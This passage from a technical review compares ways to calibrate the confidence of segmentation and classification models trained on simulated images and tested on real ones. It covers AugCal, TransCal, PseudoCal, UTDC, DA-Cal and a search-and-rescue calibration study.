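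This fits the idea that augmentation helps DCA by ensuring that the network still makes mistakes on its training images. As we would expect if that were true, DCA alone lowered IC-ECE more on Cityscapes street scenes (1.9 points) than on VisDA (0.3 points). But the two tests also use different networks and adaptation methods, and the VisDA differences are small compared with their error bars.

The extra benefit of the combination also fits the team's own explanation, that augmentation brings simulated images closer to real ones. The network's accuracy on the augmented training images would help decide between the two explanations. If it stays near 100 per cent, augmentation can't be helping by causing the network to make mistakes during training.

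The base HRDA model labelled 82.0 per cent of pixels correctly with a confidence above 0.95. This share fell to 80.7 per cent with PASTA alone and 80.1 per cent with DCA alone, but rose to 84.0 per cent with both. A system that acts only on very confident predictions would therefore have more correctly labelled pixels to use with the combination than with the base model, but fewer with either method alone.

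### Other augmentations and losses

The next table swaps one part of AugCal at a time, again with transformers on Cityscapes.

| Variant | ECE, entropy min. | IC-ECE, entropy min. | PRR, entropy min. | ECE, HRDA | IC-ECE, HRDA | PRR, HRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AugCal | 5.34 | 77.7 | 45.9 | 2.86 | 81.9 | 68.9 |
| PASTA and DCA | 3.43 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 2.45 | 79.1 | 70.4 |
| RandAugment and DCA | 2.34 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 2.77 | 77.9 | 69.5 |
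| PASTA and MDCA | 3.22 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 2.92 | 80.8 | 68.5 |
| PASTA and MbLS | 2.90 | 72.5 | 61.6 | 2.68 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With entropy minimisation, every variant clearly improved on the base model, and RandAugment gave better ECE and PRR than the default PASTA. The choice of variant mattered more with HRDA. RandAugment lowered ECE by less than its standard error and reduced mIoU by 1.5 points, while MDCA made ECE and PRR slightly worse.

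The comparison between augmentations does not fit well with the theory behind AugCal, under which calibration should improve as the distance between simulated and real images shrinks. PASTA and RandAugment bring GTAV equally close to Cityscapes, as measured in the AugCal paper, but with entropy minimisation one gives an ECE of 3.43 and the other 2.34. Something other than the measured distance must explain the difference, and it may just be variation between training runs.

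MbLS, which limits the gaps between logits, had the largest effect on HRDA's mistakes, lowering IC-ECE by 11.7 points, but it also lowered mIoU from 75.6 to 71.2. A less accurate model makes new mistakes, and if many of these have low confidence, they lower the average confidence across mistakes without changing the model's confidence in the old ones. PRR barely changed, so the mistakes were hardly easier to find. DCA had the best overall results with HRDA, but both alternatives had a lower ECE with entropy minimisation.

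### How much weight to give DCA

The team trained the two segmentation transformers with seven different weights for DCA:

| DCA weight | mIoU, entropy min. | ECE, entropy min. | IC-ECE, entropy min. | PRR, entropy min. | ECE, HRDA | PRR, HRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AugCal | 65.7 | 5.34 | 77.7 | 45.9 | 2.86 | 68.9 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 2.88 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 2.94 | 70.0 |
| 0.5 | 69.3 | 2.71 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 2.77 | 70.6 |
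| 1 | 70.3 | 3.43 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 2.45 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 66.2 | 3.55 | 70.2 | 62.7 | 2.25 | 70.5 |
| 10 | 64.3 | 3.28 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 2.50 | 69.2 |
| 20 | 55.4 | 4.17 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 2.43 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 6.06 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 7.68 | 56.5 |

The model trained with entropy minimisation at a weight of 100 is less confident in its mistakes than any other model in the table, but it is useless, with 27.7 mIoU. Tuning the weight on IC-ECE alone would select this model.

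The gradients of the two losses explain why large weights do damage. Take a wrong prediction with confidence *p* in an underconfident batch. Cross-entropy pushes the top logit down with a gradient of *p*, while DCA pushes it up with λ*p*(1 − *p*), where λ is its weight. The sum is

$$p\,\big[1 - \lambda(1-p)\big]$$

With λ = 1, this sum is *p*², which is always positive, so training always lowers the logit of the wrong class. With λ = 5 and *p* = 0.6, the sum is −0.6, and training makes the wrong class more likely. In an overconfident batch, the same λ and *p* give a sum of −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8 for a right prediction, so training lowers the logit of the correct class. When λ is 1 or less, DCA can weaken cross-entropy's effect on the top logit but never reverse it. Accuracy in the table holds for weights up to 1 and falls at larger weights.

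Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend a weight below 5. They compared weights using labels for the same Cityscapes photographs on which they report their main results, which a developer without real labels couldn't do. Choosing the weight this way probably didn't inflate the results much. With entropy minimisation, all weights from 0.1 to 1 beat the base model on every measure, and the weight they chose, 1, didn't give the lowest ECE. The gradient argument is also a reason to stay at or below 1, and it doesn't require real labels.

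The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much training runs vary. At the three weights from 0.1 to 1, mIoU is 69.7, 69.3 and 70.3, and ECE is 2.88, 2.71 and 3.43, with no trend in either. If the weight matters little in this range, two runs of the same method can differ by about a point of mIoU and 0.7 points of ECE. The HRDA transformer's gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than these differences, while the gains for entropy minimisation, 4.6 and 1.9 points, are well above them.

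### Evidence from beyond the two tests

These experiments cover only two shifts, GTAV to Cityscapes and VisDA, and none of the networks started from a foundation model such as DINOv2, as the most accurate networks now do. AugCal helped HRDA less than it helped entropy minimisation, so it may help these newer networks even less, but two base methods are too few to establish a trend.

A study of spacecraft images gives a reason to choose augmentation carefully. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained networks on 28,000 simulated images to estimate a satellite's position and orientation, then tested them on photographs of a physical model. One set of photographs was taken in soft, diffuse light like that reflected from Earth, and the other under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight, with hard shadows and glare. Dolgov's augmentation changed brightness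 and contrast and added blur, noise and artificial glare to prepare the networks for harsh light.

In networks whose last stage was free to adapt to the simulated images, augmentation helped mainly under soft light. It reduced the average rotation error there from 67 to 57 degrees, and the error fell in all three training runs. Under harsh light the error fell from 88 to 84 degrees, which is within the variation between runs. When Dolgov kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the final layers, augmentation helped more under harsh light. The effect of an augmentation therefore depended on the network as well as the images, much as RandAugment worked better with entropy minimisation than with HRDA.

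Augmentation didn't solve the confidence problem there either. Dolgov used simulated images to set error margins that should contain the true rotation 90 per cent of the time. Across the four combinations of network and augmentation, they contained it only 9 to 15 per cent of the time under harsh light and 21 to 38 per cent under soft light. This shows how badly calibration on simulated images can fail when augmentation is the only protection against the shift. It isn't direct evidence against AugCal, because these networks were trained without a calibration loss or real images.

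Li and colleagues, who revisited the shift from GTAV to Cityscapes in 2026, are sceptical of calibrating on simulated images for a related reason. They write that corrections fitted to the source after training often transfer poorly to the target. AugCal changes the network during training, so this criticism doesn't apply to it in the same way, but its calibration loss also depends only on simulated images.

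## Correcting confidence with unlabelled real images

A model's confidence can also be corrected after training, most simply by temperature scaling. A team without real labels can fit the temperature *T* on labelled simulated images held out from training. Published results conflict on whether this helps on real images, and several newer methods use unlabelled real images to do better.

### A temperature fitted on simulated images

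The table gives the ECE on real images, in per cent. The last column shows the best that a single temperature can do, with *T* fitted using all the real labels.

| Test and model | Uncorrected | *T* from simulated images | *T* from real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, MDD (Wang and colleagues) | 30.5 | 29.1 | 7.4 |
| VisDA, MCD (Wang and colleagues) | 25.7 | 23.2 | 1.8 |
| VisDA, mean of six methods (Hu and colleagues) | 16.2 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
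| VisDA, CDAN (Joo and Klabjan) | 21.6 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| GTAV to Cityscapes, DAFormer (Li and colleagues) | 12.6 | 10.3 | not given |
| GTAV to Cityscapes, unadapted (Hu and colleagues) | 7.9 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

In the partial repeat on VisDA, which used 80 per cent of the simulated images, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a temperature fitted on simulated images. It raised the ECE, while AugCal lowered it. But both raised PRR by about the same amount, so a single number fitted after training did about as well as AugCal at finding mistakes.

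The same procedure can help or harm. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.99 on every simulated image and 0.95 on every real one, and is right on 75 per cent of the real images. If it is right on 97 per cent of the held-out simulated images, the fitted *T* is 1.32. This lowers confidence on real images to 0.90, which removes only about a quarter of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is right on 99.5 per cent of the simulated images, it is slightly underconfident there, so the fitted *T* is 0.87 and confidence on real images rises to 0.97. The temperature that would correct confidence on real images is 2.68 in both cases.

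A temperature below 1 would also fit the AugCal result. Zhu and colleagues found that fitted temperatures slightly worsened the ranking of mistakes on CIFAR-10. If those temperatures were above 1, to soften overconfident predictions, and the VisDA model's was below 1, which sharpens them, temperature scaling could have improved the ranking on VisDA.

### TransCal: more weight for realistic simulated images

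TransCal, the method of Wang and colleagues, also fits *T* on held-out simulated images, but gives more weight to those that resemble real ones. It works as follows:

1. Adapt the model as usual, then freeze it.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell simulated images from real ones by the model's internal features, using equal numbers of each.
3. Weight each held-out simulated image by its odds of being real. If the regression gives it an 80 per cent probability of being real, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 20 per cent, its weight is 0.25.
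4. Raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which limits extreme weights. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10.
5. Choose the *T* and λ that minimise the weighted ECE, and divide the logits of the real images by *T*.

Step 5 also corrects for chance variation in the average weight. The weights should average 1, so if they happen to average 1.2 in the held-out images, the method adjusts the estimated error by an amount that depends on how error and weight vary together. It adjusts the estimated accuracy in a similar way. On nine Office-Home tasks with CDAN, TransCal lowered the average ECE from 26.8 to 13.5 per cent. The average ECE was 18.6 per cent without the adjustments for chance and 14.5 per cent without λ.

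The method assumes that the labelling rule is the same for simulated and real images, that the two sets overlap, and that the regression's probabilities are accurate. Another weakness is that the procedure picks the λ with the lowest estimated error, which isn't necessarily the λ with the most accurate estimate. At λ = 0, every weight is 1 and TransCal becomes ordinary temperature scaling on simulated images.

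On VisDA, TransCal lowered ECE from 30.5 to 16.1 per cent for MDD and from 25.7 to 7.8 per cent for MCD. These errors are far lower than those from a temperature fitted to unweighted simulated images, but still well above the 7.4 and 1.8 per cent achievable with labels for the real images.

Penso and Goldberger tested whether the weights are useful by sorting held-out source images into five groups by weight, for adaptation from art to clip art. Accuracy was about the same in all five groups and well above accuracy on the target. Weighting can't correct an estimate of accuracy if accuracy doesn't vary with the weights. One possible reason it didn't vary is that adaptation had already made the features of the two sets similar, so the regression separated them by details that have little to do with how hard an image is to classify.

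The fitted temperatures were also too low. Across nine Office-Home tasks with an adversarially adapted model, *T* averaged 1.57 with TransCal and 1.46 with CPCS, an earlier method that minimises a weighted Brier score. The best temperatures for the target averaged 2.86, and even fitting *T* on unweighted source images came closer, at 1.87. When the source was product photographs and the target was clip art, CPCS gave a *T* of 0.50, which raised confidence, although the best value was 3.49.

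### IW-GAE: accuracy by confidence group

IW-GAE, from Joo and Klabjan, uses importance weights to estimate the model's accuracy on target images in each of ten confidence groups. Each image's new confidence is the estimated accuracy of its group.

The difficulty is choosing good weights. IW-GAE computes each group's source accuracy directly from the source labels. It also computes it a second way, using the weights to estimate the group's target accuracy and then to convert that estimate back into a source accuracy. It searches for weights that make the two results agree, keeping each weight within a confidence interval estimated from the data.

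This goal is questionable because the second calculation assumes that all target images in a group are equally likely to be classified correctly. Suppose half the source images in a group are easy, with an accuracy of 1.0, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.8, so source accuracy is 0.9. The true weights are 0.5 for easy images and 1.5 for hard ones, so target accuracy is 0.85. With the true weights, the second calculation gives a source accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.9. If every weight is 1, the two calculations agree at 0.9, but the estimate of target accuracy is also 0.9, which is too high. Only the confidence intervals can stop the method from choosing weights of 1.

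An experiment on four Office-Home tasks supports this concern. Removing the intervals raised the ECE from 10.0 to 16.8 per cent. But the matching does seem to help in practice, because a variant that appears to use the middle of each interval, without matching the two calculations, had an ECE of 24.7 per cent.

On VisDA, IW-GAE lowered ECE from 21.6 to 14.7 per cent. It can do better than the best single temperature because it sets confidence separately for each group. For adaptation from art to product photographs, its ECE was 4.7 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for a temperature fitted with target labels. However, all the images in a group have the same confidence, so a supervisor who wants to check the least confident 3 per cent of images would have to choose them from a much larger group with tied confidence.

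### PseudoCal: blended real images as a labelled stand-in

PseudoCal, from Hu and colleagues, corrects confidence using only real images. The frozen model first assigns a pseudo-label to each image. The method then pairs images with different pseudo-labels and blends them, taking 65 per cent of each pixel's value from the first image and 35 per cent from the second. Each blend gets the first image's pseudo-label, and the model's prediction for the blend counts as correct only if it matches that label. PseudoCal fits *T* to the blends and their labels, then applies it to the original real images.

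The blending is needed to produce mistakes. If the method fitted *T* directly to the pseudo-labels, every prediction would count as right, and *T* would shrink to make the model more confident. Hu and colleagues tested this on a CDAN model adapted from photographs to clip art:

| Images used to fit *T* | ECE (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 9.8 |
| Real images with pseudo-labels | 47.0 |
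| Blends of images with the same pseudo-label | 25.4 |
| Real images changed by RandAugment | 13.3 |
| PseudoCal | 1.5 |

PseudoCal relies on the cluster assumption, which is that a model tends to be right about images far from the boundary between classes and wrong about images near it. If blending doesn't change an image's predicted label, the image is probably far from the boundary. If the label stays the same in 800 of 1,000 blends, PseudoCal in effect treats the model as 80 per cent accurate.

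The share that survives depends on the blending ratio as well as the model. Ratios near 50 per cent produce too many mistakes, and ratios near 100 per cent produce too few. Hu and colleagues used 65 per cent in all their experiments and found that values from 60 to 80 per cent worked best across many tasks. However, the method does not link the ratio to the model's true accuracy.

PseudoCal works badly when the model has learned little about the target. Early in one training run, when the model's accuracy was 4 per cent, PseudoCal raised ECE from 11.1 to 46.1 per cent. Later, when accuracy was 49 per cent, it lowered ECE from 22.3 to 3.7 per cent. It can also make a small ECE slightly larger.

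Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem for street scenes. If a model has learned that sidewalks with a certain texture are road, the pixels of those sidewalks may lie far from the decision boundary, on the wrong side. Many of these predictions would stay the same after blending and so be counted as correct. Self-training tends to produce this kind of mistake.

On VisDA, PseudoCal lowered the mean ECE of six adaptation methods from 16.2 to 4.5 per cent. Its results for segmentation are mixed. For unadapted models trained on GTAV, PseudoCal lowered ECE from 7.9 to 5.7 per cent, but a temperature fitted on simulated images lowered it further, to 4.6 per cent. For an adapted MIC model, Li and colleagues found that PseudoCal did better, with an ECE of 6.0 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent for the temperature fitted on simulated images.

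### Rescaling accuracy to fit the target

Penso and Goldberger note that a model's confidence on real images is known and only its accuracy must be estimated. Their method, UTDC, estimates the model's overall accuracy on real images without labels, then uses this estimate to rescale its accuracy on simulated images. Penso's thesis also has a chapter on the method.

Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of held-out simulated images and an estimate puts its accuracy on real ones at 72 per cent. The ratio is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. UTDC sorts each set of images by confidence into bins of equal size and multiplies the simulated accuracy in every bin by 0.8:

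| Bin | Simulated accuracy | Estimated real accuracy | Real confidence | Real confidence at *T* = 2.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Highest | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The method then tries many temperatures and keeps the one that gives the smallest average gap between estimated accuracy and confidence. If there are two classes and all images in a bin have the same confidence, the best temperature is *T* = 2.55, which reduces the average gap from 0.16 to 0.03.

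UTDC assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. Under this assumption, even the most confident real predictions in the example can't be more than 80 per cent accurate. If true accuracy in the three bins were 0.45, 0.76 and 0.95, the average would still be 0.72, but UTDC would lower confidence too far in the most accurate bin. Penso and Goldberger support the assumption with a plot for one Office-Home task. Because UTDC fits only one temperature, some errors in individual bins may cancel out.

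The study tested three ways to estimate accuracy on real images without labels. The first makes 50 altered versions of the held-out simulated images, measures the model's accuracy on each version and that version's distance from the originals, and fits a straight line relating the two. It then uses the line to predict accuracy from the distance between the simulated and real images. The second, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of simulated images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The share of real images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on real images. The third trains a new model on pseudo-labels for the real images and predicts the error from how much the new model's weights differ from the original's.

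| Estimate of accuracy on VisDA | Error of the estimate (points) | Adaptive ECE after correction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| ATC | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| New model | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| True accuracy | 0 | 2.3 |

All three estimates improved greatly on the uncorrected 31.6 per cent. Using the true accuracy gave a result almost as good as the 2.0 per cent from a temperature fitted on every real label. On VisDA, the main thing UTDC lacks is therefore the model's true overall accuracy on real images.

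Estimating accuracy on real images could be harder for models trained with pseudo-labels. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of simulated images, and its confidence is above 0.8 on 90 per cent of them. If training with pseudo-labels pushes its confidence above 0.8 on 85 per cent of real images, ATC estimates an accuracy of 85 per cent, even if the true figure is 60 per cent. Penso and Goldberger tested UTDC only on models adapted by adversarial methods, and left segmentation to future work.

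### The same method in different hands

Several papers tested the importance-weighting methods on VisDA, with very different results. The table gives ECE in per cent, except that Penso and Goldberger use adaptive ECE.

| Study | Uncorrected | CPCS | TransCal | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MDD | 30.5 | 30.4 | 16.1 | TransCal |
| Wang and colleagues, MCD | 25.7 | 22.9 | 7.8 | TransCal |
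| Hu and colleagues, mean of six | 16.2 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 (PseudoCal) |
| Joo and Klabjan, CDAN | 21.6 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 14.7 (IW-GAE) |
| Penso and Goldberger, mean of three | 31.6 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 7.8 (UTDC) |

Each study's method has the lowest error in that study's tests. TransCal more than halved the mean error in one later study, lowered it slightly in another and raised it in the third. Its results also differ between similar adaptation methods. TransCal lowered ECE from 15.9 to 4.1 per cent for the CDAN model of Hu and colleagues, but raised adaptive ECE from 29.9 to 36.7 per cent for a CDAN variant tested by Penso and Goldberger, who used the original TransCal code. The networks and training runs differ, so the cause could be the models, the fitted weights or both.

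TransCal's results are more consistent on DomainNet, where it raised the average error from 12.6 to 17.7 per cent in the tests by Hu and colleagues and from 10.1 to 25.4 per cent in those by Joo and Klabjan. A developer without labels for real images could not directly detect such a failure. PseudoCal, IW-GAE and UTDC all date from 2024, and none of the three papers compares its method with the other two, so their ranking is unknown.

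### DA-Cal: a temperature for each pixel

The methods so far correct a finished model. DA-Cal, which Li and colleagues designed for segmentation, learns its correction during adaptation and gives each pixel its own temperature. A small network with three convolutional layers takes the image and its logits and outputs a map of temperatures. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the segmentation network. Divide the teacher's logits for a simulated and a real image by the temperatures to get soft labels, and train the copy on them for one step.
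2. Paste objects from the simulated image onto the real one. Test the copy on this mixed image, using true labels for the simulated parts and hard pseudo-labels for the real parts. Then change the temperature network in the direction that would have made the copy's loss lower.
3. Train the actual segmentation network on the simulated image and on a second mixed image, which contains the simulated classes left out of the first. For the real parts, use both hard pseudo-labels and soft labels with the new temperatures.

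This is a two-level optimisation, because step 2 adjusts the temperatures according to their effect on the training in step 1. The method updates only the last layers of the copy to save memory.

It isn't obvious why this should produce calibrated confidence on real images. For example, if the teacher gives road a probability of 0.88 on a pixel with two classes, the soft label for road is 0.98 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. When step 2 tests the copy on this pixel, the lower temperature gives the lower loss if the label is road, and the higher temperature does if the label is sidewalk. On a real pixel, the label in step 2 is the teacher's own prediction, so the lower temperature gives the lower loss whether or not that prediction is right. This example ignores the effect that pixels have on each other through the shared layers. Still, evidence that a prediction is wrong can come only from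 the simulated parts, and the temperature network has to apply what it learns from them to real images.

The results suggest that it does so to a useful extent. The learned temperatures are higher at object boundaries and on surfaces whose texture differs between the game and real streets. When the temperature network received the logits without the image, the ECE with DAFormer rose from 5.8 to 7.9 per cent.

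The next table compares corrections for the same MIC model, adapted from GTAV to Cityscapes. Li and colleagues average the scores over classes.

| Correction | ECE (per cent) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 0.303 |
| *T* from simulated images | 7.9 | 0.291 |
| *T* for each pixel, from simulated images | 7.4 | 0.286 |
| Average of three networks | 6.5 | 0.283 |
| PseudoCal | 6.0 | 0.283 |
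| PseudoCal with a *T* for each pixel | 5.6 | 0.279 |
| DA-Cal | 4.6 | 0.212 |

DA-Cal also raised mIoU from 75.5 to 76.3. Its ECE is lower than the 5.9 per cent of a network trained on real labels, but that network's confidence was uncorrected, so 5.9 per cent isn't a lower limit.

Giving each pixel its own temperature lowered ECE by less than half a point for the two other methods, so most of DA-Cal's advantage probably comes from how it learns the temperatures or from training the segmentation network on softer labels. Its Brier score is much lower than PseudoCal's, although their ECEs differ by only 1.4 points and mIoU rose by less than a point. DA-Cal may lower confidence mainly on wrong pixels, which would make mistakes easier to find. PRR or AUROC would test this, but the paper reports neither.

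### Are soft labels worse because they are miscalibrated?

Li and colleagues base DA-Cal on the argument that the lower mIoU from soft pseudo-labels shows that these labels aren't perfectly calibrated. Even if the proof were sound, this conclusion would add very little, because hardly any network is perfectly calibrated and the argument doesn't show how much of the 7-point loss comes from miscalibration.

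Their experiments provide better evidence that miscalibration caused the problem. When they trained on soft labels corrected by DA-Cal, without hard labels, mIoU rose from 61.3 to 67.5, which recovers most of the loss, and ECE fell from 8.6 to 6.8 per cent.

Another possible explanation is that the temperature network made the labels sharper. At *T* = 0.25, a soft label of 0.7 in a two-class problem becomes 0.97, which is almost a hard label. The objective in step 2 favours low temperatures on real pixels, and the temperature maps show low values wherever predictions are reliable. Training on soft labels with a single fixed temperature below 1 would separate the two explanations. If mIoU recovered just as much, sharper labels would be enough to explain the gain, and DA-Cal's success would no longer be evidence that calibration makes pseudo-labels useful.

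### Costs and the comparison with AugCal

PseudoCal is the easiest of these methods to add to a finished model. It needs one pass over blended real images and no simulated ones, so a team can use it without the model's training data. TransCal also needs the held-out simulated images and a logistic regression. UTDC needs those images and an estimate of accuracy, which takes very little compute with ATC but requires 50 altered image sets with the straight-line method.

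DA-Cal requires a new training run. With DAFormer, it increased training time from 16.2 to 22.5 hours and memory from 9.8 to 13.4 gigabytes. One version also runs the temperature network whenever the model is used. Another builds the temperatures into the training loss and adds no computation when the model is used, with nearly the same results (an ECE of 6.0 instead of 5.8 per cent, and 69.1 mIoU instead of 69.4). Averaging three networks triples the computation for both training and use.

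Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer to calibrate during training because temperature-based corrections often need extra steps, such as setting aside data or training another classifier. This is a good reason to use AugCal if a team is about to train a model anyway. For a model that already exists, those extra steps take much less work than retraining it.

None of the papers that introduced TransCal, PseudoCal, UTDC, IW-GAE and DA-Cal compares its method with AugCal. The closest indirect comparison is between two MIC models with almost the same mIoU. DA-Cal cut ECE by 56 per cent on one, and AugCal cut it by 14 per cent on the other. But one study averages over classes and the other over images, so the difference could be partly due to how they measure ECE.

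A direct comparison would also need to include PRR. A higher temperature lowers the confidence of every prediction, so it automatically lowers OC. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, *T* = 2 reduces confidence from 0.936 to 0.74 whether or not the prediction is right. AugCal could therefore have the higher OC and still be better at ranking mistakes below correct predictions. Because the methods work at different stages, a team could also train with AugCal and then apply PseudoCal.

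### What a few real labels would achieve

All these methods are substitutes for information that a small number of real labels would provide directly. The tests with real labels in the tables use the whole labelled target set, but UTDC's results on VisDA suggest that far fewer labels would suffice, since knowing the overall accuracy was almost enough.

Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of real images. If a team labels 100 of them at random, its estimate of accuracy will be wrong by about 3.7 points on average. ATC, the best label-free estimate on VisDA, has a similar error of 3.5 points. With 400 labelled images, the average error falls to about 1.8 points. Labelling takes little work on VisDA because each image needs only one label from 12 classes.

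A team could check a segmentation model's calibration by labelling one random pixel in each of 1,000 photographs, without outlining every object. If the model is right on 95 per cent of pixels, this would estimate its overall accuracy with an average error of about 0.6 percentage points. Using only one pixel per photograph would also avoid sampling neighbouring pixels, which are often wrong for the same reason. Rare classes would need extra labels, because a class that covers 0.5 per cent of pixels would appear only about five times in the sample.

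A small set of labelled images can show whether a correction has failed. In Penso and Goldberger's VisDA tests, TransCal left an average calibration error of 39 per cent. If most of that error were in one direction, 50 labelled images would be enough to reveal it, because the model's accuracy on them would usually be within about 7 points of its true accuracy.

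## When a low calibration error misleads: abstention and prediction sets

Even with labelled real images, a team can misjudge a model's confidence if the model labels only part of each image. Expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the predictions a model makes, so a model that leaves out the hard parts of a scene can have a lower ECE. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in search-and-rescue (SAR) robots.

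The experiments used two models and 1,240 images of one disaster arena: 505 renderings and 735 photographs of a physical copy. The test sets contain 52 renderings and 72 photographs. One model classifies the terrain in every 64-by-64-pixel patch as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a YOLO segmenter, assigns each pixel one of nine classes or leaves it blank if its score is too low. Emission coverage is the share of pixels that the segmenter labels.

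| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 0.604 | 0.581 |
| Classifier, ECE | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| Segmenter, accuracy where scored | 0.540 | 0.985 |
| Segmenter, ECE where scored | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Segmenter, emission coverage | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The paper doesn't say whether either model was trained on simulated images. It calls the classifier "pretrained" and describes the segmenter's training data only as a nine-class search-and-rescue dataset. If the segmenter was trained on photographs, the renderings were unfamiliar to it, which could help explain its lower accuracy on them. The study therefore shows how two trained models behave on photographs and renderings, but not how training on simulated images affects confidence.

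### A good score on very few pixels

The segmenter's ECE fell because it labelled far fewer real pixels, and the ones it labelled had confidence near 1 and were nearly all correct. Its threshold for labelling a pixel was only 0.001, so the 99 per cent it left unlabelled had confidence near 0.

The scores cover even less of the scene than the emission coverage suggests, because they count only labelled pixels whose true class is grass, gravel or wood. The real test images contained 217,528 such pixels, or 0.3 per cent of all pixels at full resolution. The segmenter's most common label, a special class called S100, made up more than half of the labelled real pixels, and the scores included almost none of those.

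On simulated images, by contrast, at least three quarters of the scored mistakes were pixels of grass, gravel or wood that the segmenter had given another label, mostly S100. Some of these mistakes may arise because the segmenter's classes don't match the annotators'. The comparison also depends on very few photographs. The paper shows a photograph in which the segmenter labelled 44 per cent of the pixels. If that photograph is in the test set, it alone accounts for more than half of the labelled real pixels.

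Dividing the number of correct pixels by the total number of pixels avoids rewarding a model for leaving pixels blank. By this measure, the segmenter did worse on real images, labelling 0.3 per cent of pixels correctly compared with 0.6 per cent on simulated images, even though its accuracy on the pixels that were scored nearly doubled.

Leaving out parts of an image can raise ECE as well as lower it. Wang, Gong and Wang attribute a high ECE on one dataset to leaving out background pixels, which the models had trained on. By contrast, Argüello Ron and colleagues normally scored the terrain classifier only on patches with a clear terrain label, and its ECE on real images rose from 0.403 to 0.567 when they included the rest. That increase is about nine times the difference in ECE between simulated and real images.

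Arbitrary labels can make a calibration error meaningless. *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that temperature scaling lowered a detector's calibration error from 0.927 to 0.136. But the labels came from file names. A simulated frame, for example, counted as positive if its number was even. The lower error therefore doesn't show whether the detector recognises victims or terrain. The paper acknowledges that the method needs validation against expert annotations.

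### Thousands of patches from a few images

The terrain classifier's reliability diagrams indicate that it is overconfident throughout. If so, its mean confidence is at least about the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which is 0.99 on simulated images and 0.98 on real ones. Because the classifier is almost certain of nearly every prediction, its ECE is close to its error rate, and the 0.018 rise in ECE on real images mainly reflects a 0.023 drop in accuracy.

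To test whether that rise could be due to chance, Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled the test data 10,000 times. When they drew individual patches, the 95 per cent interval for the change in ECE ran from 0.005 to 0.032. When they drew whole images, keeping each image's patches together, it ran from −0.022 to 0.059, which includes zero. The second interval is about three times as wide, so the patches carry about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent patches. Even the second interval may be too narrow, because different photographs of one arena can show the same piece of ground.

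### One correction, opposite results

The researchers then fitted corrections to the confidence scores on simulated validation images and applied them unchanged to the real images. They tried temperature scaling, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to each class's scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. The table gives the ECE.

| Correction | Classifier, simulated | Classifier, real | Segmenter, simulated | Segmenter, real |
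|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Platt | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

The classifier needed almost the same correction on simulated and real images because its confidence was about 0.99 and its accuracy about 0.6 on both. The temperature of 12 that suited the simulated images therefore also suited the real ones.

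The segmenter was right on 54 per cent of the scored simulated pixels, so the fit lowered its confidence with a temperature of 19. On real images it was right on 98.5 per cent, and its high confidence was already close to correct. The corrected model's calibration error on real images was 0.642, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 0.985 − 0.642 = 0.34. The temperature corrected too much here, whereas in adaptation studies a temperature fitted on simulated images tends to correct too little.

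The classifier's improved calibration is less impressive than it looks. Replacing every confidence with 0.604, the classifier's accuracy on the simulated test images, would give an ECE of only 0.023 on the real ones, lower than any of the three corrections achieved. But a constant confidence can't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The study reports no ranking score, so it doesn't show whether the corrected confidence is any better at finding mistakes. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also raised the classifier's accuracy on real images from 58.1 per cent to 65.0 and 66.7 per cent respectively, because they can change the predicted class.

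### Sets of classes instead of one confidence score

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes for each image or patch, designed to include the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a held-out, labelled calibration set. The method scores each calibration example by ranking the classes from most to least probable and adding up their probabilities until it reaches the true class.

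A pixel might have probabilities of 0.936 for road, 0.047 for sidewalk and 0.017 for building. Its score is the running total of these probabilities, from the most likely class down to the true class. That is 0.936 if the true class is road, 0.983 if it is sidewalk and 1 if it is building. With 99 calibration examples and a 90 per cent target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new pixel contains every class whose running total is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, the set for this pixel is road and sidewalk.

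The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

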